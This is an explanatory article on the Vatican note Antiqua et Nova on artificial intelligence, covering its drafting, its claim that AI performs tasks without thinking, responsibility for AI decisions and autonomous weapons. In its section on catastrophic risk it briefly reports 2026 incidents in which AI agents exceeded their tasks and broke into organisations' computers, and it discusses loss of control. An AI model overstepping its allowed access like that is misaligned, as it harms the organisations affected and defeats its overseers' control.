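# Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández and the Vatican note Antiqua et Nova on artificial intelligence

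## Cardinal Fernández and how the note was prepared, up to January 2025

*Antiqua et Nova*, published by the Vatican on 28 January 2025, is a Catholic Church document on artificial intelligence (AI) and how it differs from human intelligence. Its Latin title, taken from the opening words, means "ancient and new", and the text has 117 numbered paragraphs. Two departments of the Vatican's central administration, called dicasteries, issued it together: the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, whose prefect, or head, is Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, whose prefect is Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça. Both prefects and one deputy from each dicastery signed it. *Antiqua et Nova* addresses first the people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops, and then anyone who thinks technology should serve human beings (paragraph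 5).

A doctrinal office helped prepare the note because the two dicasteries treat AI as a subject that involves what a human being is, which is a matter of doctrine. Antiqua et Nova says that one goal of AI is to imitate the human intelligence that designed it (paragraph 3), and that Christian tradition treats intelligence as part of what it means for people to bear the image of God (paragraph 1). Its central claim, that AI systems perform tasks but do not think, is therefore equally a claim about people.

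Fernández, born in 1962, is an Argentine priest and theologian. He headed the theology faculty of the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina and was then the university's rector from 2009 to 2018. Jorge Bergoglio, the archbishop who nominated him as rector, became Pope Francis in 2013. At a 2007 conference of Latin American bishops in Aparecida, Brazil, Bergoglio had relied on Fernández's skill at combining many people's views into a single text. Francis made him archbishop of La Plata in 2018, prefect of the doctrinal dicastery in July 2023 and a cardinal that September. White (2024), in *Pope Francis’ rottweiler*, calls him Francis's longtime theological adviser, and journalists commonly credit him with a hand in several of Francis's major texts.

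### The office and the weight of a note

Pope Paul III founded the doctrinal dicastery in 1542 as the Roman Inquisition. Today it promotes and protects Catholic teaching on faith and morals, and a separate disciplinary section handles cases of clerical sexual abuse. For much of its history, it put protecting doctrine ahead of promoting it. When Francis appointed Fernández, he published a letter asking the new prefect to advance theological knowledge rather than hunt for possible errors. White reads the appointment as an attempt to rethink how the department works and to make Francis's reforms outlast him.

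The commentary *AI and the Vatican* contrasts *Antiqua et Nova* with the notes of recent decades, which often corrected doctrinal errors or reviewed practices contrary to the faith. *Antiqua et Nova* condemns no theologian and settles no dispute inside the Church. According to the commentary, its main purpose is to help believers and non-believers understand what AI is and how to use it well.

A note ranks below an encyclical, which is a major teaching letter that a pope issues in his own name. A note belongs to the dicastery that writes it, but the pope's approval raises its standing. According to *Donum Veritatis*, a 1990 instruction from the same doctrinal office, documents that the pope has expressly approved share in his ordinary teaching authority. Church law distinguishes two kinds of approval. Under the common kind, the text remains an act of the dicastery, and the pope makes it his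 own act only through the rarer "specific" kind, which the document must state explicitly. The closing formula of *Antiqua et Nova* records only that Francis "approved this Note and ordered its publication", which is the common kind. The note is therefore official teaching, but not an act of Francis as an encyclical would have been. AI did not receive an encyclical until May 2026, when Francis's successor published *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*.

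The note is also not a law. Vatican City State adopted binding rules on AI in the same month through a separate decree, which prohibits discriminatory uses and sets up a commission to oversee experiments. The National Catholic Register's *Cardinal Fernández* reported that the decree covers the institutions of the city state but not all of the Church's central administration.

### What the note gathers up

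Little in the text was new to people who had followed the Vatican on AI. Gerard O'Connell, covering the release for the Jesuit magazine America, described the note as "breaking little new ground" while bringing earlier teaching together in one document. Bishop Paul Tighe, the Irish deputy who signed for the culture section of his dicastery, described its aim similarly. In the Vatican News interview *Bishop Tighe*, he said it was meant to bring together reflections that different Church bodies had been developing separately for years.

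The most important of the older ideas comes from *Laudato si'* (2015), Francis's encyclical on the environment. In it he attacked the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating every problem as solvable by technology alone. He acknowledged that technology has "remedied countless evils", a phrase the dicasteries quote (paragraph 38 of the note), but he objected to the assumption that goodness and truth follow automatically from technological and economic power. People who assume this measure success by efficiency and can set aside dignity or fraternity for its sake. Francis also warned against losing sight of the whole and of how things relate to one another, and the dicasteries repeat his words when they caution against using AI as the main way of interpreting the world (paragraph 32). Paragraph 54 explicitly applies the idea of the technocratic paradigm to AI.

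Journalists say *Laudato si'* is one of the encyclicals Fernández helped to write, so he may have a personal connection to this material. It is unclear how much he contributed to the passages on technology, which the note cites simply as Francis's.

Meanwhile several Vatican bodies were learning about AI on their own. Catholic News Service's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document* traces this interest over more than forty years, above all to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists that advises the Holy See but has no power to set policy. In 2016 the academy held a workshop on the "Power and Limitations of Artificial Intelligence". Dulle (2025), in a history of the Vatican's work on AI, notes that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, attended.

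The Minerva Dialogues, annual closed meetings between Vatican officials and people from Silicon Valley, also began that year. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*, they started after a group of technology executives, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how to contact the Vatican. Tighe attended the first meeting. Around 2018, Francis called him in, said that business people had urged the Church to reflect on AI more deliberately, and told him to keep the contacts going.

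The best-known product of this period is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which had until then dealt mostly with issues such as abortion, euthanasia and genetic research, launched it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. (Dulle dates its publication to September of that year.) The signatories endorse the principles of transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy in AI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI, did much of the work on it and coined the word "algor-ethics" for the general idea. By January 2025 almost 70 organisations had signed. The pledge is broad enough that companies could sign it without agreeing with the Church about what a human being is, which is the question the note later took up.

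Francis spoke about AI only occasionally at first. In September 2019 he told a Vatican seminar on the digital age that false data generated with AI could manipulate the opinions of millions and endanger democratic institutions. He returned to the subject in February 2020 in an address to the Academy for Life, which the dicasteries cite for his description of the present as an "epochal change". In March 2023 he spoke to participants in the Minerva Dialogues.

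In 2024 Francis produced three major texts on AI within six months. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January, which was devoted to AI, he asked for an international treaty to govern the technology's development. In his message for the World Day of Social Communications, dated 24 January, he wrote of a "wisdom of the heart" and warned that the word "intelligence" can itself mislead when applied to machines. Both points reappear in the note (paragraphs 5 and 35). On 14 June he addressed the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, at their summit in southern Italy. He insisted on keeping room for human control over the choices that AI programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it". He also argued that technology always carries the worldview of its inventors, a point the dicasteries adopt in paragraph 41.

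The sequence matters for reading the note because so much of it is quotation. Killaloe Diocese's *Vatican dicasteries publish new AI document* (2025), a news summary from the day after the note was published, accurately states that Francis's warnings "provide the outline".

### Dignitas Infinita

On 8 April 2024, between the peace message and the G7 speech, Fernández's office published *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration on human dignity that also bears on technology. In Catholic teaching, human dignity is the worth every person has, whatever their abilities, because they are created in God's image. Fernández oversaw the writing and told the National Catholic Register in March 2024 that the document had gone through several versions.

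Its second half lists grave violations of dignity, from poverty and war to human trafficking, and ends with "digital violence" (paragraphs 61 and 62). Fernández's office grants that digital technology can promote dignity, but sees it tending towards a world of growing exploitation, exclusion and violence. The first example is how easily false news and slander can destroy a person's good name. Most of the others come in a quotation from Francis: cyberbullying, pornography, sexual exploitation, gambling, addiction, and a gradual loss of contact with concrete reality. The declaration also describes the paradox that people find themselves more isolated as the means of connecting multiply. All of this concerns the internet and social media, so it is hard to call it a teaching on AI.

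*Antiqua et Nova* drew mainly on the declaration's account of the person. It cites the declaration in at least seven footnotes, for the meaning of "rational", the dignity of the body, and the principle that a person who cannot exercise his or her abilities loses no worth (paragraph 34). That last principle is important later in the note because it rules out the inference that people are worth less if machines outperform them.

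### From many initiatives to one text

The earliest documented hint of a joint text dates from December 2021, when the ethicist Brian Patrick Green interviewed Tighe. *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022) quotes Tighe as saying that the Vatican "is not the most coordinated administrative unit", with different people doing different things. He hoped that the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central policy office, would pull their work together. He also thought the time might have come to sketch "an eventual intervention" on AI, but added that he did not mean an encyclical: "You first have to build yourself up." He already had *Laudato si'* in mind as a ready framework. The synthesis eventually came from two dicasteries, not from the Secretariat.

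The following year, a reform of the Vatican's administration merged Tighe's office, the Pontifical Council for Culture, with the department for Catholic education, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Vatican News asked Tighe why the note appeared when it did, he first cited ChatGPT, which had made AI available to ordinary users. Educators wanted to know whether it would help their students or depersonalise teaching. Bishops also asked for guidance during their *ad limina* visits, the regular trips on which they report to Rome.

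Tighe had a further reason, which explains the shape of the document better than the public excitement does. He recalled that during the United Nations' work on governing AI, people had acknowledged that the technology raises questions about the future of humanity, but had put them aside because there were too many views about them. He did not want the Church to do the same. He also mentioned social media, whose potential many people had embraced without foreseeing the polarisation that followed. He said more than once that the note was not the final word.

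Some of the groundwork for the note appeared in a 2024 book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, edited by M.J. Gaudet, N. Herzfeld, P. Scherz and J.J. Wales. It was published by the AI Research Group of the Centre for Digital Culture, which is part of Tighe's dicastery and grew out of the contacts Francis had asked him to pursue. The podcast page of AI and Faith presents the book as part of the Vatican's involvement with AI. Footnote 14 of the note cites about a hundred pages of it for a fuller treatment of the ideas about human nature on which the argument rests. The book is therefore the obvious place to look for the background to the note's paragraphs on human nature, though the citation does not prove that the group drafted any of them.

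The footnotes also indicate that work on the text was under way in October 2024 and continued past mid-November, at most two months before the pope approved it. One gives an access date of 21 October for a web page, and another cites a speech that Francis gave on 15 November.

According to the Holy See Press Office's *Audiences* (2025), Francis was to receive Fernández and Tolentino de Mendonça on the afternoon of 14 January 2025, together with Tighe and Monsignor Armando Matteo, secretary of the doctrinal section. He approved the note at that audience. The next day Fernández told the National Catholic Register that the document would come out at the end of the month. The note is dated 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian on whom its account of intelligence relies. Fernández, Tolentino de Mendonça, Matteo and Tighe signed it.

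It is much less clear who wrote the note. It has no list of drafters, and neither Tighe's interview nor the press reports of January 2025 name any or attribute particular paragraphs to either of the two offices. The nearest thing to an attribution is McGarry's description of Tighe as "one of the main movers" behind the note, in *The financial heavyweight, the media guru and the abuse investigator* (2025). The history supports this, since Tighe had the contacts, the research group and the idea of an intervention years before Fernández arrived in Rome. The many citations of *Dignitas Infinita* suggest that the doctrinal office did more than sign the note, but any Vatican drafter might have cited that declaration in a text on dignity nine months after it appeared. Fernández shares formal responsibility for every paragraph, but there is no public evidence that he wrote any particular sentence.

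## What the note says about intelligence and responsibility

The dicasteries begin their case about machines by disputing how the word "intelligence" is used. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy organised a summer workshop at Dartmouth on the new field of AI, and he defined its problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being (paragraph 7). This defines intelligence by performance. So does the Turing test, which the note describes as treating a machine as "intelligent" if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's (paragraph 11). On this functional account, a system is intelligent if it performs the tasks that intelligence performs, however it does so. The dicasteries object that people then assume the word means the same thing for humans and machines (paragraph 10).

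*Antiqua et Nova* describes intelligence as belonging to the whole person. It takes from Thomas Aquinas the names for two ways in which one intelligence works. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, as when someone sees that a whole is greater than its part. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning, which depends on *intellectus* for its starting points (paragraph 14). According to the note, body and soul form a single nature, so human beings normally know things through the body (paragraphs 16 and 17). They also learn with and from other people (paragraph 18) and want the truth for its own sake, a desire that leads finally to God (paragraphs 21 to 23). The note's examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say (paragraph 27).

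An AI system has no body or personal history, and it processes data by computation (paragraphs 30 to 33). The dicasteries conclude that it has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12), and that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35). They accept the use of "thinking" for machines if it means calculation (footnote 12). They extend their conclusion to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature" (footnote 10).

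The argument is valid if "intelligence" means the faculty of an embodied person who seeks truth and lives among others. But a defender of the functional account can accept this and reply that the conclusion follows only from that definition. The dicasteries still have to show that judging, inferring and understanding require the whole person, not just that humans do these things as whole persons.

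### What the proofs of 2026 overturn

Some of the dicasteries' statements describe the technology as it stood, so they can become outdated. The note calls current systems "narrow" AI, each built for a limited job such as translating or predicting a storm's path (paragraphs 8 and 9). That description did not fit the leading chatbots even in January 2025. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law without special prompting, as Menuge (2025) recounts in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*. Menuge argues against this view, but accepts that such models are far less specialised than earlier AI.

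Mathematics offers a harder test. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, has certified the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said in her first reactions that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes specialists had been using (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In May an OpenAI model had already disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, though human mathematicians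 improved on it within weeks.

Antiqua et Nova describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming" (footnote 12). If creativity means coming up with ideas that nobody has had before, machines now have it, and no programmer wrote those ideas into the model. The note partly concedes this when it says that AI can find solutions its programmers did not foresee (paragraphs 3 and 8). But it also says that creativity needs "a personal subjectivity" for its full realisation (footnote 40), and no theorem can show whether a model has that. The note's remark that most AI relies on statistical inference rather than logical deduction (paragraph 8) also needs correcting, because models trained by statistical methods now write deductions that a proof checker accepts.

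The proofs do support the dicasteries on one point, that producing a correct chain of steps differs from grasping why a theorem is true, much as *ratio* differs from *intellectus*. When OpenAI released its results, Aaronson reported that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. In these cases, though, the human readers lacked that grasp, and the proofs do not show whether the models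 had it.

*Antiqua et Nova* also says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships (paragraph 32). Turing (1950) listed similar claims, including that a machine would never tell right from wrong, fall in love or "do something really new". He thought people had generalised from the limited machines they had seen. The word "currently" leaves room for his objection, but the note makes unqualified claims elsewhere. Paragraph 61, for example, rules out real empathy in any AI application.

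### What no performance could refute

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who name a feat that would change their minds and then, once AI achieves it, name another. This complaint does not apply to footnote 10, because the dicasteries say in advance that no feat would count. But that position needs an argument about what thinking is, and the footnote does not give one.

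Functionalism, the philosophical position the dicasteries oppose, is more demanding than the Turing test. It holds that a state is a belief or an inference because of what causes it, which other states it interacts with and what it leads to. McCarthy and Claude Shannon pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Functionalists can agree with the dicasteries that this would not be intelligence, because nothing in the table plays the role of an inference. But if a machine had inner states that played all the roles that beliefs and inferences play in a person, functionalists would ask why those roles amount to thought in a brain and not in the machine. Calling the machine "functional" does not answer that question, since functionalists say the same of people.

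Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that AI must fall short only if some essential part of cognition cannot be computed. He finds no generally accepted argument that any part is uncomputable, with the possible exception of conscious experience. In paragraph 31, the dicasteries describe AI as "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework". To establish that this limits AI's capacity for thought, they would therefore need to show that thought goes beyond computation.

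Turing's best-known reply concerns consciousness. Professor Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing answered that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, nobody could know that another person thinks, but in practice people follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan, and explains why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Examiners accept this kind of evidence from students, so they need a reason to reject it from a machine.

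A possible reason is that people credit one another with thought partly because they share the same kind of body and origin, while a system trained on human writing might give the right answers even if it didn't understand them. That weakens the evidence from conversation but does not show that the machine doesn't think. Turing claimed less for his test than paragraph 11 suggests. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and Rapaport reads the test as describing how people come to treat something as intelligent, not as defining intelligence.

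### The Thomist answer

Followers of Aquinas have an argument that does not depend on consciousness, so Turing's reply to Jefferson does not answer it. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, explains that in this tradition human sensations and desires are bodily, like a dog's, but matter cannot form universal concepts or reason with them. Any circle drawn or imagined has a particular size, but the concept of a circle applies to circles of every size. People can also understand the difference between five million trees and 4,999,999 without being able to picture it.

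Klima (2022), in *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural*, turns this into a proof. He argues that the senses register an object's features together with its place and time, because the object acts on a bodily organ at a particular place and time. A natural representation in matter therefore always represents a particular thing. The intellect has universal representations, so it is not material. Computers are material, so Klima holds that the general meaning of the words they process comes from the people who formed the concepts. He concludes that an AI system "will never form new concepts".

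Feser defends a related argument by the philosopher James Ross. An adding machine's past outputs all fit addition, but they also fit some other function that gives the same answers so far and different ones for larger numbers. Ross holds that no physical fact about the machine, including any number of further outputs, settles which function it is computing. A person who adds, however, is definitely adding, so Ross concludes that this kind of thinking is not wholly physical. If Ross is right, his argument would also apply to more capable machines and would give footnote 10 the support it lacks. The dicasteries mention abstraction (paragraph 13 and footnote 16) but do not set out an argument of this kind.

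Klima's and Ross's arguments face serious objections. The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan observed that a thirsty horse wants any water, not a particular bucketful, so a bodily power can be directed at things in general. Klima replies that the horse is merely indifferent between particular buckets. Similarly, a photograph of an egg that looks like every other egg is still a photograph of one egg. But a neural network trained on millions of eggs is not much like a photograph, since it can recognise eggs it has never encountered. Klima would say that the network only rearranges material traces of particular eggs, but this assumes the premise in dispute. A critic of Ross can say that brains are as indeterminate as adding machines and that it only seems to people that they mean addition. Feser, following Ross, considers this self-defeating, because anyone who reasons to that conclusion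 relies on definite thoughts.

The Unique Games proof is also a problem for Klima's claim about concepts. He could answer that the new code, however strange, combines concepts that humans already had, and he limits his argument to simple concepts such as "dog" or "tree". With that limit, the claim is not about discovery in mathematics, so the proofs of 2026 neither confirm nor refute it.

Another difficulty comes from within the tradition, because Thomists believe that God joins an immaterial intellect to the human brain, which is also material. The fact that a computer is material therefore cannot alone show that it has no such intellect. Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots’ Souls, or Transformers*, considers whether chatbots have one. Modern Thomists treat applying general terms to particular things as the clearest sign of a grasp of universals, and chatbots appear to do this. Lazzari rejects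 the conclusion that they have immaterial intellects, mainly because systems trained only on text never abstract anything from objects in the world. That reason is weaker for models that also process images and sound. He also argues that training finds correlations between parts but never produces a grasp of the whole, which assumes that such a grasp is more than finding correlations.

Turing made the theological version of this point. He argued that insisting God could not give a machine a soul limits God's power, and that people who built such a machine would be no more irreverent than parents who have children. *Antiqua et Nova* does not address this argument. On Thomist premises, the dicasteries can say that nobody has reason to believe God has given a machine a soul, which is a weaker claim than that he could not.

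The dicasteries' appeal to the body is weaker still as an argument about thinking in general. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He sees no good reason to call this impossible, and he points out that Aquinas believed angels think without senses. On Aquinas's own view, then, a thinker need not have a body, although angels are immaterial and so are no model for a thinking computer. Chalmers claims only that this argument fails to show that language models cannot think.

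### Dignity without ability

In paragraph 34, the dicasteries warn that equating human intelligence with AI may lead people to value one another by the work they can do. They respond with the principle they took from *Dignitas Infinita*, and they name an unborn child, an unconscious person and a suffering older person as people whose dignity is intact.

The Anglican writer cadoyle thinks *Antiqua et Nova* still invites people to measure others by cognitive ability, as some have already done to disabled and elderly people. In cadoyle's view, this is the next step if intelligence is what makes people human. Cadoyle would instead base human identity on relationships, the body and participation in the life of God. This criticism is too harsh on the note as a whole, which discusses the body and relationships at length and rejects that inference in paragraph 34. But it does identify a tension,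 because the note also calls intelligence an "essential aspect" of the image of God (paragraph 1).

According to paragraph 34 of *Antiqua et Nova*, human dignity does not depend on ability. The note's demands on behalf of human beings would therefore stand even if paragraph 12 were false and machines could think, though the dicasteries do not draw this conclusion.

By the same principle, the dicasteries cannot argue that a machine has no moral status merely because it lacks some ability. They rightly hold that a newborn baby has dignity even though it cannot reason. They would presumably reply that a baby is a being of a rational kind, created in God's image, while a machine is something people made. But then moral status depends on what kind of thing the machine is, and whether it can think is part of the evidence for that. Someone who rejects the theology would also ask whether the machine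 can suffer, which the dicasteries do not discuss.

### Who answers for a decision

Paragraphs 36 to 48 move from what AI is to how people should use it. The dicasteries argue that only a person is a moral agent, because only a person acts freely, accepts the consequences and can listen to conscience (paragraph 39). They judge technology by its ends, its means and the view of human beings that its makers have built into it (paragraphs 40 to 42). Their test throughout is dignity, and they adopt Francis's formula that new technologies are ethically sound to the extent that they respect human dignity and increase its expression "at every level of human life". This standard applies to developers, owners, operators, regulators and users (paragraph 43).

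Antiqua et Nova places responsibility first on the people who develop, produce, manage and oversee an AI system, but says its users share it (paragraph 46). Users who follow a machine's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. The note acknowledges that this is hard to apply to deep neural networks, because people often cannot reconstruct how these reach their results and the harm may appear only years later (paragraph 44). It also mentions the risk of humans losing control of systems that learn independently (paragraph 45). In response, it says that ultimate responsibility must rest with human decision-makers and that someone must be accountable at each stage.

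Suppose a bank buys a model to predict which borrowers will default. A woman applies for a loan, the model gives her a low score, and the loan officer refuses her. Neither the officer nor the bank can tell her why. The model has learned to treat her postcode as a warning sign because people there were poor when the developer collected the data.

The bank's end, avoiding bad loans, is legitimate, but its means are a problem because it has judged her by her neighbours and cannot give her a reason she could challenge. Under the dicasteries' principles, the developer is responsible for the data, for testing the model for bias and for what the model aims to predict. The bank's managers are responsible for buying a system they could not explain and for the score below which staff refuse a loan. The officer is responsible for following the score without looking at the applicant's circumstances.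 Regulators should make sure the bank cannot blame the software. Since a single refusal reveals little, someone must keep checking whether refusals cluster in certain districts.

Antiqua et Nova gives no rule for dividing the blame when several people each did a little wrong. The officer made the final decision but may have had ten minutes, no access to the model and a manager who discourages exceptions. Placing "ultimate responsibility" on that officer would be unfair and would let the people with more power over the system escape blame. The requirement of accountability at every stage suggests that the managers and the developer share responsibility.

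All of this would hold even if machines could think. An employer remains answerable for work delegated to an employee, even though the employee can think. If a machine were a moral agent, it might share the blame, but the bank would still owe the woman an explanation.

### The EU AI Act and UNESCO

Secular lawmakers had set similar requirements before the note appeared. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and banks using them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. Those staff must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2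 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them.

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It says governments should make sure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. It also says that people may hand over control in limited contexts but not their ultimate responsibility, and that AI systems should not receive legal personality.

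For the refused loan, all three texts lead to much the same demands: a person with real power to reverse the result, a system open enough to question, and an institution that answers for the outcome. EU law is the most specific about who must do what, and it carries penalties. The dicasteries ask more of the individual, because they take responsibility to include "care for others", not merely accounting for results (paragraph 47). An officer who followed every procedure could therefore still have failed the applicant.

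Both the note and the secular texts invoke human dignity. UNESCO's member states appeal to the equal and inherent worth of every person, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with dignity. Unlike the note, neither secular text bases that worth on creation in God's image or describes conscience as directed towards a supreme good.

This difference could matter if careful trials showed that loan officers who overrule the model make more mistakes, and discriminate more, than the model does alone. EU legislators require oversight to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they would have less reason to have officers review each decision. The dicasteries would still have a reason to keep a human being in charge, since they quote Francis's view that machines make technical choices while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding" (paragraph 46).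 But they would have to explain why an applicant should accept a worse decision because a person made it.

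## What the note says about war, work, relationships and other uses

Starting in paragraph 49 of the note, the dicasteries apply their principles to particular uses of AI. If a person judges loan applications worse than a machine does, keeping the person in charge may cost an applicant some money. The dicasteries insist most firmly on human control in war, where the same choice can lead to deaths.

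### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without direct human intervention. The dicasteries object that such weapons make war "more viable" (paragraph 99). Catholic teaching permits force in legitimate self-defence, but only as a last resort. A government that can fight without risking many of its own soldiers presumably has less reason to try everything else first. The dicasteries also fear an arms race and more weapons than people can oversee. They quote Francis's 2024 peace message, in which he wrote that remote control had made militaries less aware of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it.

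Antiqua et Nova also objects that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making" (paragraph 100), a phrase taken from Pope Francis. It repeats his call at the G7 summit for states to reconsider developing these weapons and to prohibit their use, because "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The note doesn't draft a rule of its own. In its own words, it asks less specifically for the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for AI in armaments (paragraph 103).

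The argument from moral judgment meets the same difficulty as human control of loans. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of panic or revenge, and a machine feels neither, so an autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See, which represents the Church in diplomacy, answered this in a paper for UN talks in November 2026. It argued that distinguishing fighters from civilians and keeping an attack proportionate require human virtues that no machine can exercise. This is more convincing about proportionality, because a commander must weigh civilian deaths against a military gain with no common unit for comparing them. Telling an ambulance from a tank is closer to a recognition task, which better sensors and software can improve.

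The argument that autonomous weapons make war easier does not depend on what machines can judge. Better weapons might even strengthen it, since a government would expect less protest against a war with few civilian deaths. But Francis was speaking about remotely controlled weapons, which have a human operator. If the argument works, it also counts against those weapons, which the dicasteries do not ask anyone to prohibit. A country resisting an invasion could also answer that cheap autonomous drones make its self-defence viable.

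### The Geneva talks in 2026

The Holy See has sought a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. In September 2025 it told the UN Security Council that these weapons lack moral judgment, using the words quoted in paragraph 100 of the note, and backed an immediate moratorium (Holy See, 2025).

By the autumn of 2026 the idea of international controls had wide support. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites as evidence a UN resolution that 163 countries voted for on 29 October. The next day Francis's successor, Pope Leo XIV, said that AI must be "disarmed" and urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) also quotes a joint statement from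 August in which the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned against designing weapons "that make it easier to wage war", the same reason the dicasteries give in paragraph 99.

At the conference, which began on 16 November, the Holy See asked for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons while states negotiated a binding treaty. The treaty would ban systems that target people or are likely to kill people by accident, and regulate the rest. This proposal is more precise than Francis's call but milder in one respect, because he had wanted to ban all use of these weapons.

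The talks ended on 21 November without a treaty or a commitment to one. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. They have until 2028. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block what most others want. At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, while the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on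 AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have already used drones that strike targets independently, though so far only in a few places. A ban agreed in 2028 might therefore come after the weapons are common.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The dicasteries move from weapons to "existential risk", the fear among some AI researchers that the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. They say this danger "demands serious attention" because it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction (paragraph 101). Many researchers worry more broadly that a very capable system could escape human control even if nobody had armed it. The dicasteries come closer to this worry in paragraph 45, where they mention losing control of systems that learn independently. They ask how to make sure that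 AI works for people and not against them, but leave the question open.

In paragraph 102, *Antiqua et Nova* calls the risks of AI itself "theoretical" and treats misuse by people with malicious intentions as the more pressing concern. The note argues that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, but past atrocities show how people can abuse the power it gives them.

In 2026, AI agents went beyond their tasks and broke into real organisations' computers without anyone intending it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* by the independent evaluator METR (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* by the AI company Anthropic (2026). Loss of control in this limited sense is no longer theoretical. The incidents came nowhere near destroying a region, so the dicasteries could still rank malicious use first for the harm it may do soon.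 But their ranking overlooks well-meaning developers who set up a system badly. The Holy See's paper of November 2026 partly corrects this by describing a danger that neither side in a conflict would need to intend. In a passage quoted by Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it warns that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation".

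### Work

The dicasteries expect AI to raise productivity, create some jobs and free people for more inventive tasks (paragraph 66). But they think employers often use it in ways that make workers keep pace with machines, rather than having machines support workers. Workers can then lose their skills and spend the day on rigid, repetitive tasks while software monitors them (paragraph 67). The dicasteries also quote Francis's warning that replacing workers with AI risks "disproportionate benefit for the few".

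Antiqua et Nova warns that if a handful of corporations control the main AI applications, those corporations could keep most of the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it (paragraph 64). It also warns that these companies could use AI to steer public opinion in their own interest (paragraph 53).

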